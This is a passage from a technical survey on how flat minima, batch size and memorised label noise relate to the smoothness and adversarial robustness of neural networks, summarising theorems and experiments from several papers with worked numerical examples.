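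The left-hand side is a Sobolev seminorm, a standard measure of how much a function varies, computed here on the training points. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2k}$ of a vector is the $2k$-th root of the sum of its entries' $2k$-th powers. Here is the part of the limit that follows the first fraction, for a million weights and $\eta = 0.1$:

| Order $k$ | $B = 20$ | $B = 2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,472 | 4,472 |
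| 5 | 59 | 372 |

Batch size again matters only for the higher orders. For $k = 1$, Wu and Su's limit on the trace replaces 4,472 with 4.5.

The second step moves away from the training points. A nearby input $x$ has the same effect on the first layer as the training input $x_i$ with slightly altered weights. Ma and Ying assume that the weight gradient cannot grow too much under such small alterations: it stays below $c$ times its original size plus one, for some constant $c$. For every $x$ within a small enough distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$, they then obtain

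$$|f(x) - f(x_i)| \le \frac{c\sqrt d\,\|W_1^\top\|_{2k}}{\min_i\|x_i\|_{2k}}\left[\left(\frac{2nN}{B}\right)^{\frac{1}{2k}}\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\eta}} + 1\right]\epsilon$$

This guarantees robustness, but only to very small perturbations at realistic sizes. Take 2,000 CIFAR-10 images in two classes labeled $+1$ and $-1$, a million weights, $B = 20$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, and suppose that $c$ and the ratio of norms are both 1. The output can then change by at most about $2{,}940\,\epsilon$. It has to change by 1 to reach the decision boundary, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to 0.00034. Changing a single pixel value by the usual 8/255 is a perturbation about 90 times larger than that.

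The number of examples $n$ appears because a limit on the average still allows one example to be very steep if most are mild. With 50,000 examples, the input gradient at one example can be up to 224 times the root mean square over all of them. A guarantee that the output changes little around $x_i$ is also unhelpful if the network has memorised a wrong label there, because nearby inputs then get the wrong label too.

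For the guarantee to cover most test images, they must also lie close to some training image. Ma and Ying argue that this is plausible when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. To test whether smoothness extends beyond the training set, Gamba and colleagues measured the empirical Lipschitz constant on unseen CIFAR-10 images and on random noise far from any image. It stayed bounded on both and rose and fell with width as before. This is encouraging, but the measurements are again averages over inputs that no attacker chose.

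### A flatter solution with a steeper function

The inequality needs a first layer whose weights can all vary independently. Without that, the flatter of two solutions can be the steeper one. Consider

$$f(x) = u_1^2x_1 + u_2^2x_2$$

with one training example, $x = (2,1)$ and $y = 2$, and squared loss. This is the sparse regression model with two coefficients. The slopes $\beta_1 = u_1^2$ and $\beta_2 = u_2^2$ fit the example whenever $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$. The derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights are $2u_1x_1$ and $2u_2x_2$, so the Hessian trace is

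$$4u_1^2x_1^2 + 4u_2^2x_2^2 = 16\beta_1 + 4\beta_2$$

A slope on the larger coordinate $x_1$ costs four times as much curvature as the same slope on $x_2$. If the sign of $f$ gives the predicted class, three solutions compare as follows:

| Slopes $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ | Hessian trace | Input gradient norm | Smallest Euclidean perturbation that reaches $f = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 16 | 1 | 2 |
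| (0.8, 0.4) | 14.4 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| (0, 2) | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The flattest solution has the largest input gradient and is the easiest to fool. With fresh label noise and a small learning rate, SGD drifts towards it from any solution that fits the data and in which both weights are nonzero. A large learning rate without label noise has a similar effect. At $\eta = 0.15$ the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 13.3, which rules out the first two solutions but not the third.

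The inequality does not apply because $u_1$ multiplies only $x_1$ and $u_2$ multiplies only $x_2$. A full matrix could imitate a change in $x_2$ through a connection from the large coordinate $x_1$ to the second hidden unit, but this network has no such connection.

Adding the missing connections reverses the ranking. If each factor first gets its own weight, so that $f = v_1u_1x_1 + v_2u_2x_2$ with $v_1 = u_1$ and $v_2 = u_2$, the traces for slopes $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ become 8 and 4, in the same order as before. Connecting each coordinate to the other hidden unit with a weight of zero leaves the functions unchanged but adds $v_1^2x_2^2 + v_2^2x_1^2$ to the trace, which is 1 for the first solution and 8 for the second. The totals are 9 and 12, so the smoother function now has the flatter minimum.

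The same concern applies to convolutional layers. Their matrices are mostly zeros and repeat a few filter weights at many positions, so some changes to the image have effects that no change to those weights can reproduce. For convolutional networks, the measured correlations are therefore better evidence than the inequality.

Even with a full first layer, equally flat minima can have very different input gradients if $\|W_1\|$ varies. Take $f(x) = v\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ with the same training example and $v = 1$. The weights $w = (0.8, 0.4)$ and $w = (10.8, -19.6)$ both give an output of 2 and a trace of 9, but the input gradients have norms 0.89 and 22.4. The two solutions differ only along $(1,-2)$, which is perpendicular to the training input. The training loss has no gradient with respect to $w$ in that direction, so SGD leaves that component of $w$ at its starting value, with or without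 label noise. Small starting weights, rather than flatness, prevent the problem. A large image dataset covers far more directions, although the images may vary very little along some of them.

### Stable minima of shallow ReLU networks

Another line of work avoids $\|W_1\|$ by describing the function directly. A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function, in which each hidden unit adds a kink. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry showed in 2021, as Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, that an interpolating solution at which SGD can stably settle under squared loss satisfies

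$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \le \frac1\eta - \frac12$$

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the sum of the changes in slope at the kinks, each multiplied by $g$ at the kink's position. The function $g$ depends only on the training inputs. It is large near the middle of the data and falls to zero at the edges.

When many inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, $g$ is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9. With $\eta = 0.1$, the slope can therefore change by at most 68 at a kink in the centre and by at most about 55,000 at a kink at 0.9.

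This kind of smoothness differs from a small input gradient. It limits how sharply the function bends, so a steep straight line still counts as smooth. FGSM fooled the logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s 99% of the time, even though the model's score was linear in the input.

Nacson and colleagues extend the result to inputs of any dimension. Write the network as a sum of units $a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i\cdot x - b_i)$, plus a constant, where each $v_i$ has length 1. Each unit folds the function along a hyperplane, and $|a_i|$ is the change of slope across the fold. The condition becomes

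$$\sum_i |a_i|\,g(v_i, b_i) \le \frac1\eta - \frac12$$

Rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change $a_i$. Nacson and colleagues also call a function stable if SGD can settle at even one of the weight settings that compute it. Dinh and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't apply here.

Two experiments tested the condition, one using gradient descent on 100 random points in 20 dimensions and the other using SGD on 512 handwritten 0s and 1s in batches of 16. In both, larger learning rates gave flatter minima and functions with weaker folds. On the digits, accuracy on new images also improved.

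The condition does not include batch size, because the proof uses only the upper limit of $2/\eta$ on the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which is the same for every batch size. Nacson and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for batch size might tighten the result, but they consider its effect secondary in practical settings. These theorems are therefore much better evidence about the learning rate than about batch noise.

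These results also don't carry over to deeper networks. Nacson and colleagues give a counterexample, a pyramid-shaped function of two or more inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - |x_1| - \dots - |x_d|)$. Its weighted sum of folds is infinite, so stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate it arbitrarily well at any fixed learning rate. A network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly, and gradient descent can converge to that solution.

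### Where the limit weakens in high dimensions

Networks don't always interpolate, especially when labels are noisy. According to *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), Qiao and colleagues (2024) dropped the interpolation requirement for one-dimensional inputs. They showed that stable minima cannot overfit in that setting, because the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data disappears as the dataset size $n$ grows. Strictly inside the range of the data, the squared error falls as $n^{-4/5}$, which is close to the best possible rate.

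Liang and colleagues extend the analysis to many dimensions, and the results are much less favourable. Without interpolation the limit on the folds gains a term that grows with the training loss $L$:

$$\sum_i |a_i|\,g(v_i,b_i) \le \frac1\eta - \frac12 + (R+1)\sqrt{2L}$$

where $R$ is the radius of a ball that contains the inputs. For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, $g$ is proportional to $(1-|b|)^{d+2}$ for a fold at distance $|b|$ from the centre. Halfway to the edge this factor is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.00024 in ten. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, which is exactly where the limit has almost no effect.

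Provably, no method can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for all functions that satisfy such a limit. In nine dimensions, halving the error then takes at least 32 times as much data. When weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, keeps a network's weights small, the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data shrinks at least as fast as about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data.

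The hard cases involve units that are active on very few inputs. A high-dimensional ball has room for an enormous number of non-overlapping caps near its surface, and a ReLU unit can be nonzero on just one of them. Such a unit can have large weights and still add little to the Hessian, because the Hessian averages over all the training examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

They also found it in practice when they trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions, using full-batch gradient descent with $\eta = 0.9$. The largest Hessian eigenvalue hovered around $2/\eta \approx 2.2$, so the solution was flat by the stability criterion. Yet each unit was active on no more than about 10% of the data and kept large weights. With weight decay and a small learning rate, all the units stayed active and their weights stayed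 small.

In a separate test with one to five dimensions, the error of plain gradient descent in five dimensions fell only as about $n^{-0.1}$, so sixteen times more data would cut it by about a quarter. With weight decay, the error fell faster than $n^{-0.5}$, so the same increase in data would cut it by at least three quarters.

It may matter a great deal here whether flatness is measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or by its trace. Suppose that separate units fit each of 512 examples, so that the weight gradients of different examples are perpendicular, and that each gradient has squared norm 512. The Hessian then has 512 eigenvalues of 1. Its largest eigenvalue is well below the limit of 2.2, but its trace is 512. Fresh label noise with a small learning rate lowers the trace, and Wu and Su's stability limit for SGD also applies to the trace. Label noise and the SGD limit might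 therefore both prevent shattering that full-batch descent permits, but Liang and colleagues trained only with full-batch descent, so their experiments don't settle this.

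## Theory: why memorising wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable

A network can memorise fixed wrong labels only if its output changes quickly near each one. Suppose a network with a single output fits two inputs a distance $r$ apart, one with output $+1$ and the other with $-1$. On the straight line between them, the output changes by 2 over a length of $r$. Somewhere on that line, the input gradient therefore has a norm of at least

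$$\frac{2}{r}$$

If the nearest cat and dog photographs in a clean dataset are 4 apart, fitting their labels requires a slope of only 0.5. But a cat photograph mislabeled "dog" may be only 0.5 away from a correctly labeled cat, and fitting both requires a slope of at least 4. More data brings such pairs closer together. For inputs on a line, doubling the number of examples $n$ halves the typical gap and doubles the required slope. With ten input coordinates, the typical gap shrinks as $n^{-1/10}$, so doubling the data raises the required slope by only about 7%.

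The steep part can be anywhere between the two inputs, so geometric complexity and the empirical Lipschitz constant may miss it. An attacker doesn't need to find it, because they can move from an ordinary cat photograph to the wrongly labeled one, where the network has memorised the label "dog". So any new input within $\epsilon$ of a wrongly labeled example of its own class adds to the adversarial error at radius $\epsilon$, however the network behaves elsewhere.

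### How many wrong labels are enough

Sanyal and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Take $N$ balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ in the space of inputs, and let $c_1$ be the probability that a random input falls in at least one of them. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Each ball has probability at least $c_2/N$, for some $c_2 \le c_1$.
- All the inputs in any one ball belong to the same class.

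Each training label flips once, before training, with probability $p$. If the number of training examples satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{N}{p\,c_2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at radius $\epsilon$.

In the proof, each training example has probability at least $p\,c_2/N$ of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. With the required number of examples, the chance that a given ball contains no wrong label is at most $\delta/N$, so the chance that at least one of the $N$ balls contains none is at most $\delta$. Two points in the same ball are at most $\epsilon$ apart, so the attacker can move any input in the ball to a wrongly labeled example. With 100 balls that each hold 1% of the data, a noise rate of 5% and $\delta = 0.01$, about 18,400 training examples make every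 input vulnerable.

The single-class assumption is hard to justify for real images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, compared distances between CIFAR-10 images and found that images of different classes are not much farther apart than images of the same class. A ball large enough to contain many cat images therefore probably contains some dog images too.

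Their own theorem drops both assumptions. Take any region of the input space with probability $\mu$, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ needed to cover it. If

$$n \ge \frac{8N}{\mu\,p}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least $\mu/4$ at radius $\epsilon$.

The proof starts with whichever class is more common in the region, say cats. Cats make up at least half of the region's probability, so with high probability at least $\mu n/4$ of the training examples are cats from the region. We discard every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of the cats. There are at most $N$ such balls, so the remaining ones hold at least half of the cats. Each cat from the region has probability at least $p/(2N)$ of both landing in a given remaining ball and being labelled "dog".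 For $n$ this large, every remaining ball very probably contains such an example, and the attacker can move all the other cats in the ball to it. At least half of the cats are therefore vulnerable, which is at least a quarter of the region. The balls may also contain dogs, because the argument counts only cats.

With $N = 100$, $p = 5\%$, $\mu = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem requires about 158,000 training examples and guarantees an adversarial error of 25%. It does not assume that the 100 balls are equally likely or that each holds a single class. When both are true, the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues guarantees an error of 100% from about an eighth as many examples.

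Both conditions depend on the number of wrong labels, $pn$, not their share. In the second example, the threshold is about 7,900 wrong labels, whether those are 5% of 158,000 labels or 1% of 792,000. So if a classifier memorises every label, collecting more data of the same quality makes it more vulnerable.

### Why these theorems don't explain the experiments

The number of balls can be enormous. MNIST images have 784 pixels. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the balls are cubes with sides of 0.2, and covering every possible image takes $5^{784}$ of them, or about $10^{548}$. Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate of the required sample size is $10^{784}$. Yet experiments show the effect with the 50,000 training images of MNIST.

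Real images fill only a small part of this space, so fewer balls should be enough. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could make the explanation work for CIFAR-10. If the data had $k$ effective dimensions, multiplying $\epsilon$ by 4 should reduce the noise rate needed for a given adversarial error by a factor of about $4^k$. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, the factor was about 7, which gives $k \approx 1.4$. This is too low, because CIFAR-10 surely has more than two effective dimensions.

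Choosing a smaller region sometimes helps. Suppose a fifth of the data lies in a single cube that one ball can cover, and the rest is spread out. With 5% wrong labels and $\delta = 0.01$, about 4,200 examples guarantee an adversarial error of 5%, regardless of the number of dimensions. A dataset with many near-duplicates might have a dense region like this, but the guarantee would cover only that part of the data.

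A better proof cannot remove the problem without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, where the class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½. Their classifier is wrong only at the mislabeled training points themselves. Even with $1.01^d$ training examples, its adversarial error for Euclidean perturbations smaller than ¼ goes to zero as $d$ grows. For $d = 3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion. The error is small because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about 1.4 apart, so hardly any new input is within ¼ of a training example.

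### How the learner's bias spreads the damage

A network that memorises a wrong label is unlikely to make an error only at that single point. Its architecture and training method favour some ways of fitting the data over others, a preference known as inductive bias. Paleka and Sanyal prove that this bias can make memorised wrong labels much more harmful to adversarial robustness.

In their example, all the data lies on a line in a plane, with one class on the left and the other on the right. One kind of classifier fits each wrong label with an infinitely narrow spike on the line. Another fits it with a T-shaped region, which has an equally narrow stem crossing the line and a wide head slightly above it. Both give the wrong class only at isolated points on the line, so their natural error is zero. But every input beneath the head of a T is vulnerable, because an attacker can push it upwards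 into the head.

Suppose the line has length 100, ten examples have wrong labels, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The spikes then expose at most 2% of the line. If the head of each T extends 2 units to either side, the Ts can expose up to 40% of it.

The theorem assumes the T shapes, so it shows only that such a bias would be harmful. Paleka and Sanyal also looked for the pattern in a small neural network. They trained it on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped and almost no variation along the third coordinate. At a height of 0.04 along that coordinate, the network assigned nearly every point to one class, and at $-0.04$ it assigned nearly every point to the other. An attacker could therefore fool it almost anywhere with a change of 0.04, although only a small part of the data lay that close to a wrong label. The result is suggestive, but a toy problem with one nearly constant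 coordinate is very different from classifying photographs. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, a sample size polynomial in the numbers of neurons and input coordinates is enough to guarantee vulnerability.

Inductive bias can also prevent memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues construct a problem in which the inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the class depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number contain an odd number of ones. A classifier limited to rules of this kind assigns the same class throughout an interval, so it cannot fit a wrong label next to a correct one. With enough data, the rule with the fewest training errors has no natural or adversarial error. A classifier made of arbitrary intervals can fit every wrong label with no natural error, but its adversarial error is then at least 10%.

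### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Paleka and Sanyal compare random label flips with an attacker who chooses where to place a set number of wrong labels in the training data. In their analysis, random flips are nearly as harmful. If the attacker can achieve an adversarial error of $R$ at radius $\epsilon$, random flips cause an adversarial error of at least $R/2$ at radius $2\epsilon$, given a training set larger by a logarithmic factor and a factor of $2/R$.

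The proof again uses balls, now centred on the attacker's chosen points. It ignores balls that contain little data. If enough training points are mislabelled at random, each remaining ball will eventually contain at least one. This takes more mislabelled points than there are balls, because some land in balls that already contain one. The radius doubles because two points in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ can be $2\epsilon$ apart.

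The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for random wrong labels than for chosen ones. If 100 chosen wrong labels make 80% of inputs vulnerable, it takes about 2,300 random ones to guarantee, with 99% probability, that 40% are vulnerable. The guarantee also requires doubling the attack radius, which is a large change in high dimensions because it multiplies the volume the attacker can reach by $2^d$.

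Wrong labels do much less harm in some parts of the data than in others. Suppose that half of the data comes from a few common groups and the other half from a very large number of rare ones. If wrong labels occur only in the rare groups, a classifier can fit them all and remain almost fully robust, because few inputs lie near any of them. Fitting them guarantees a substantial adversarial error if the same overall noise rate is spread evenly over the data. Human labeling errors may be closer to the less harmful pattern, since Paleka and Sanyal found that the CIFAR-10 images human annotators mislabeled tend to be atypical of their class.

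### Regression and the largest error within reach

Similar results hold for regression, where the labels are numbers with random errors. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculate the lowest worst-case squared error that any interpolating method can achieve under attack. For a target function with $\beta \ge 1$ derivatives, it is, up to constant factors,

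$$\epsilon^2 + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|x_i - x\|\le\epsilon}\xi_i^2$$

where $\xi_i$ is the label error of example $i$. The $\epsilon^2$ term reflects how much the true function can change within the attacker's reach, and the next term is the usual error from having limited data. Every method has to pay these two. Interpolation adds the last term, because the attacker can move the input $x$ to whichever training example within reach has the largest label error.

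This extra error depends on the number of training examples within reach, which is roughly $n\epsilon^d$. The error is proportional to that number when it is far below 1, stops shrinking once it reaches about 1, and grows as $\log(n\epsilon^d)$ for larger numbers. An interpolating method eventually does worse than one that always predicts zero. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Fitting the labels only approximately doesn't help much, because a method that misses every label by up to a fixed multiple of the noise level has extra error of the same order.

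Without an attack, interpolation need not cost anything. Some interpolating methods have an ordinary error that shrinks at the best possible rate. In a simulation with 80 training points on a line, Peng and Yang compared several methods with and without an attack of size 0.05, for which each input has about two training points within reach. The table gives median squared errors:

| Method | Fits the labels | No attack | Attack |
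|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | No | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | Nearly | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial that interpolates | Exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exactly | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| ReLU network with the smallest weights | Exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Without an attack, the interpolating local polynomial was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, but under attack it was five times worse. The network did worst, although its results varied widely between runs.

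Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. This is true in their setting, but it has the same limitation as the results for classification. The extra error under attack is large only when the attacker can perturb an input enough to reach other training examples, and with thousands of input coordinates and small perturbations, there may be none within reach.

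### Linear models, where overfitting can be harmless or ruinous

In linear regression, a model can be vulnerable at an input even when no training example is nearby, because a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can shift the output of a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$ by $\epsilon\|w\|$ at any input. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, use this fact to study benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well on new inputs.

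Suppose each input has a few strong coordinates, which determine the true value, and $q$ weak ones with variance $S/q$ each. The weak part of an input then has a squared length of about $S$. If $q$ is much larger than $n$, the weak parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the label error $\xi_i$ by adding $\xi_i/S$ times the weak part of example $i$ to its weights, which barely affects the other examples. For label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, fitting all $n$ errors has two effects:

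$$\text{added squared error on a new input} \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{q}, \qquad \text{added } \|w\|^2 \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{S}$$

Let $n = 1{,}000$, $q = 100{,}000$ and $S = \sigma^2 = 1$. The added squared error is 0.01, because the weak part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to the added weights. But those weights have a norm of about 32, so an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 in their direction shifts the output by about 3.2, which produces a squared error of about 10.

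Hao and Zhang prove this more generally for the solution with the smallest weights. Under standard conditions for benign overfitting, and with label noise that isn't too small, the ordinary risk goes to zero as $n$ grows while the adversarial risk, divided by $\epsilon^2$, goes to infinity. Label noise causes this divergence, because with exact labels the smallest weights that fit the data are a projection of the true weights and cannot have a larger norm.

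Hao and Zhang show that, under further conditions, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, cannot fully solve the problem at any penalty strength. Either the adversarial risk still diverges, or the ordinary risk becomes ever larger relative to that of the unpenalised solution. In the second case, the ordinary risk may still go to zero, but more slowly, and many users would accept that in exchange for robustness. The trade-off disappears if a few strong directions carry nearly all the signal, because the model can then ignore the rest.

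In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) reach a much more optimistic conclusion for classifiers. Their inputs are $+u$ for one class and $-u$ for the other, plus random noise in every coordinate, and a small share of the labels is wrong. They prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit all the training labels and still have an adversarial error close to the noise rate. This is close to the best possible result, since the test labels contain the same noise. In experiments with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, the adversarial error fell towards 10% as the dimension grew, provided that $\|u\|$ grew fast enough.

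The theorem's setting avoids both kinds of damage. The dimension $d$ must be at least of order $n^2\log n$, so training examples are far apart and an attacker cannot move one input to another. Large weights are also less of a problem in classification, because robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient norm. A typical new input is at least order $\|u\|^2/\sqrt d$ from the decision boundary. If $\|u\| = d^{0.4}$, this bound grows as $d^{0.3}$, so a perturbation of fixed Euclidean size eventually becomes too small to reach the boundary.

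The robustness therefore comes mainly from the data. Setting the training perturbation to zero in the proof gives much the same bound for Euclidean attacks, so ordinary training would also be robust here. Real images are harder to classify robustly, and adversarial training on them tends to leave many wrong labels unfitted.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to transformers. It proves that a simplified transformer can have almost no training error and a low adversarial error after adversarial training. The noise is in irrelevant patches of the image, and every label is correct, so the result doesn't show that memorising wrong labels is safe.

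### Wide neural networks

Hao and Zhang extend their result to very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move. When gradient descent fits noisy labels, the ordinary risk again goes to zero while the adversarial risk diverges. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) objects that Hao and Zhang's assumptions about the true function effectively turn the network into a linear model.

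Hou and colleagues instead analyse lazy networks with two or more hidden layers and a much broader class of smooth target functions. They find that robustness depends on whether training stops before the network fits the noise. If it stops at the right time, the adversarial risk shrinks at the best rate that any method can achieve. If training continues for longer than about $n^{1+6/d}$ units of training time, and the number of training examples within reach of an attack keeps growing, the adversarial risk is at least of order $\sigma^2\log(n\epsilon^d)$, which grows without bound.

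Their numerical tests followed this pattern, with adversarial risk first falling and then rising as training continued. They used artificial data with one and five input coordinates and a medical dataset with ten. The risk rose drastically in one dimension and levelled off at a high value in the other two cases. They also trained an actual network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. With early stopping, it produced a smooth curve close to the true one, but after full training the curve had a sharp spike at each noisy point.

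The theory keeps the input dimension fixed as the number of examples grows, and the lazy regime excludes feature learning, which image classifiers rely on. These spikes appear even though training finds the solution with the smallest norm, which is the smoothest available fit in that sense.

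## Experiments: what batch size does to smoothness and adversarial accuracy

Small batches favour flat minima, and in many networks a flat minimum limits the input gradient, but neither result guarantees adversarial robustness. Several groups have trained the same network with different batch sizes, then attacked it or measured its smoothness. They trained on unperturbed images, so any robustness was a side effect of the training settings.

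Interest in the question began with ordinary accuracy. Large batches are convenient because many processors can share the work of each step, but networks trained with them often do worse on new data. Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, argued that large batches lead to sharp minima. Their measure of sharpness, as Dherin and colleagues restate it, uses the highest loss in a small box around the final weights, in which each weight $\theta_i$ can move by up to $\epsilon(|\theta_i|+1)$:

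$$\text{sharpness} = 100 \cdot \frac{\max_{\text{box}} L - L(\theta)}{1 + L(\theta)}$$

If the loss is 0.001 at the minimum and reaches 0.5 somewhere in the box, the sharpness is about 50. Keskar and colleagues reasoned that test data differ slightly from training data, and that at a sharp minimum this difference can raise the loss a lot. Their argument was about ordinary test images, not adversarially altered ones.

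### Accuracy under attack falls with large batches

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to adversarial attacks in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*. Their main network for CIFAR-10 had two convolutional layers, two hidden fully connected layers and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch. They trained it without weight decay or dropout, using batches of 16 to 2,048, until the training loss was 0.001 or lower. They repeated every experiment at least three times.

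They then computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue and attacked the network with FGSM, changing each pixel by 0.01 or 0.02:

| Batch size | Clean test accuracy | Largest eigenvalue, training loss | Test accuracy, attack of 0.01 | Test accuracy, attack of 0.02 | Input gradient of the test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7% | 0.64 | 42.7% | 30.4% | 20.4 |
| 32 | 76.8% | 0.97 | 43.3% | 31.2% | 23.6 |
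| 64 | 77.3% | 0.77 | 44.8% | 32.6% | 21.5 |
| 128 | 78.8% | 1.33 | 39.1% | 25.2% | 14.0 |
| 256 | 78.5% | 3.34 | 34.9% | 20.0% | 14.1 |
| 512 | 79.3% | 16.9 | 25.1% | 12.9% | 10.4 |
| 1,024 | 78.5% | 51.7 | 21.6% | 8.4% | 13.3 |
| 2,048 | 77.3% | 80.2 | 16.3% | 3.8% | 18.1 |

The large-batch networks were just as accurate on clean images, so their weakness under attack doesn't come from a general loss of accuracy. The networks also classified every training image correctly without an attack, yet their accuracy on those images under the stronger attack fell from 48% at batch 16 to 4% at batch 2,048. The difference between training and test images therefore doesn't explain the weakness either.

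Nearly all of the change happened above a batch size of 64. Between 16 and 64, accuracy under attack rose by about two percentage points and the largest eigenvalue barely changed.

The pattern was similar in three other networks:

- **A deeper network on CIFAR-10.** From batch 256 to 2,048, test accuracy under the 0.02 attack fell from 38% to 16%, and the largest eigenvalue rose from 0.62 to 4.3.
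- **LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST.** From batch 64 to 2,048, accuracy under an attack of 0.2 fell from 53% to 19%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. The largest eigenvalue rose from 0.49 to 44.
- **An eighteen-layer residual network on CIFAR-100.** From batch 64 to 256, accuracy under the 0.02 attack fell only from 34% to 28%, although the largest eigenvalue rose fiftyfold.

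In the CIFAR-100 results, the row for batch size 512 is almost identical to the row for 256. Clean accuracy, eigenvalues and test accuracy under attack match to the last digit, and the training accuracies under attack differ slightly. Some of these figures were probably copied by mistake, so this experiment effectively compares three batch sizes instead of four.

Across the whole range of batch sizes, networks with higher curvature tended to be less robust, but the two measures did not track each other closely between neighbouring batch sizes. In the deeper CIFAR-10 network, doubling the batch from 256 to 512 raised the largest eigenvalue by only a fifth, from 0.62 to 0.75, yet accuracy under attack dropped by 13 percentage points. In the main network, going from 16 to 32 raised the eigenvalue by half, but accuracy under attack rose slightly.

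### The loss gradients do not explain the fall

The last column of the table shows no upward trend in the input gradient of the test loss as batch size grows. The gradient was 20.4 at batch 16, 10.4 at 512 and 18.1 at 2,048. In the deeper network, it fell from 42 to 18 as robustness fell. If large batches made networks vulnerable by making them less smooth, the gradient should have grown with batch size. The curvature of the loss with respect to the input also showed no clear relationship with robustness.

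Yao and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They suggest that large-batch networks have less stable decision boundaries, so a small perturbation can push an input across one. This may be true, but it comes close to restating the result. They also warn that curvature in the weights need not be related to robustness, as the two-weight network $abx$ also illustrates.

But the loss gradient is a poor measure of the network's own steepness. For two classes and the logistic loss, let $m$ be the margin, the correct class's score minus the other's. Then

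$$\|\nabla_x \ell\| = \frac{\|\nabla_x m\|}{1 + e^m}$$

The denominator grows exponentially with the margin, so a confident network can be very steep and still have a tiny loss gradient. This is called saturation. Three invented networks show how it can mislead:

| Network | Margin | Gradient of the margin | Gradient of the loss | Approximate distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 | 1.19 | 0.2 |
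| Q | 6 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.5 | 5 | 1.89 | 0.1 |

Q and R are both twice as easy to fool as P. Q is steeper than P, but saturation makes its loss gradient eight times smaller. R is less steep than P, but its margin has shrunk by a larger factor than its steepness. Large batches could produce either change, and we cannot distinguish them from a change in the network's own gradient by measuring the loss gradient alone.

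Averaging the loss gradient over the test set adds another problem. The denominator is close to 1 on confidently misclassified images and very large on confidently correct ones, so the average depends mostly on images that the network already gets wrong and an attacker has no need to perturb. These make up about a fifth of the test set.

The training images avoid this problem because the network classifies them all correctly. Their average loss gradient was about 0.05 at both batch 16 and batch 2,048. But the stopping rule allowed the loss to end anywhere below 0.001. If one network finished with a tenth of another's loss, its loss gradients would be roughly ten times smaller even if the gradients of their scores were the same size. So two networks with equal loss gradients could have very different score gradients.

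Finally, a gradient describes the network only very close to an image. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.02 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.1, and the network may become much steeper along the way. So these measurements don't support the idea that large batches harm robustness by making the function steeper, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. A better test would measure the margins and the gradients of the scores on the same images used in the attack.

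### Keeping the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant

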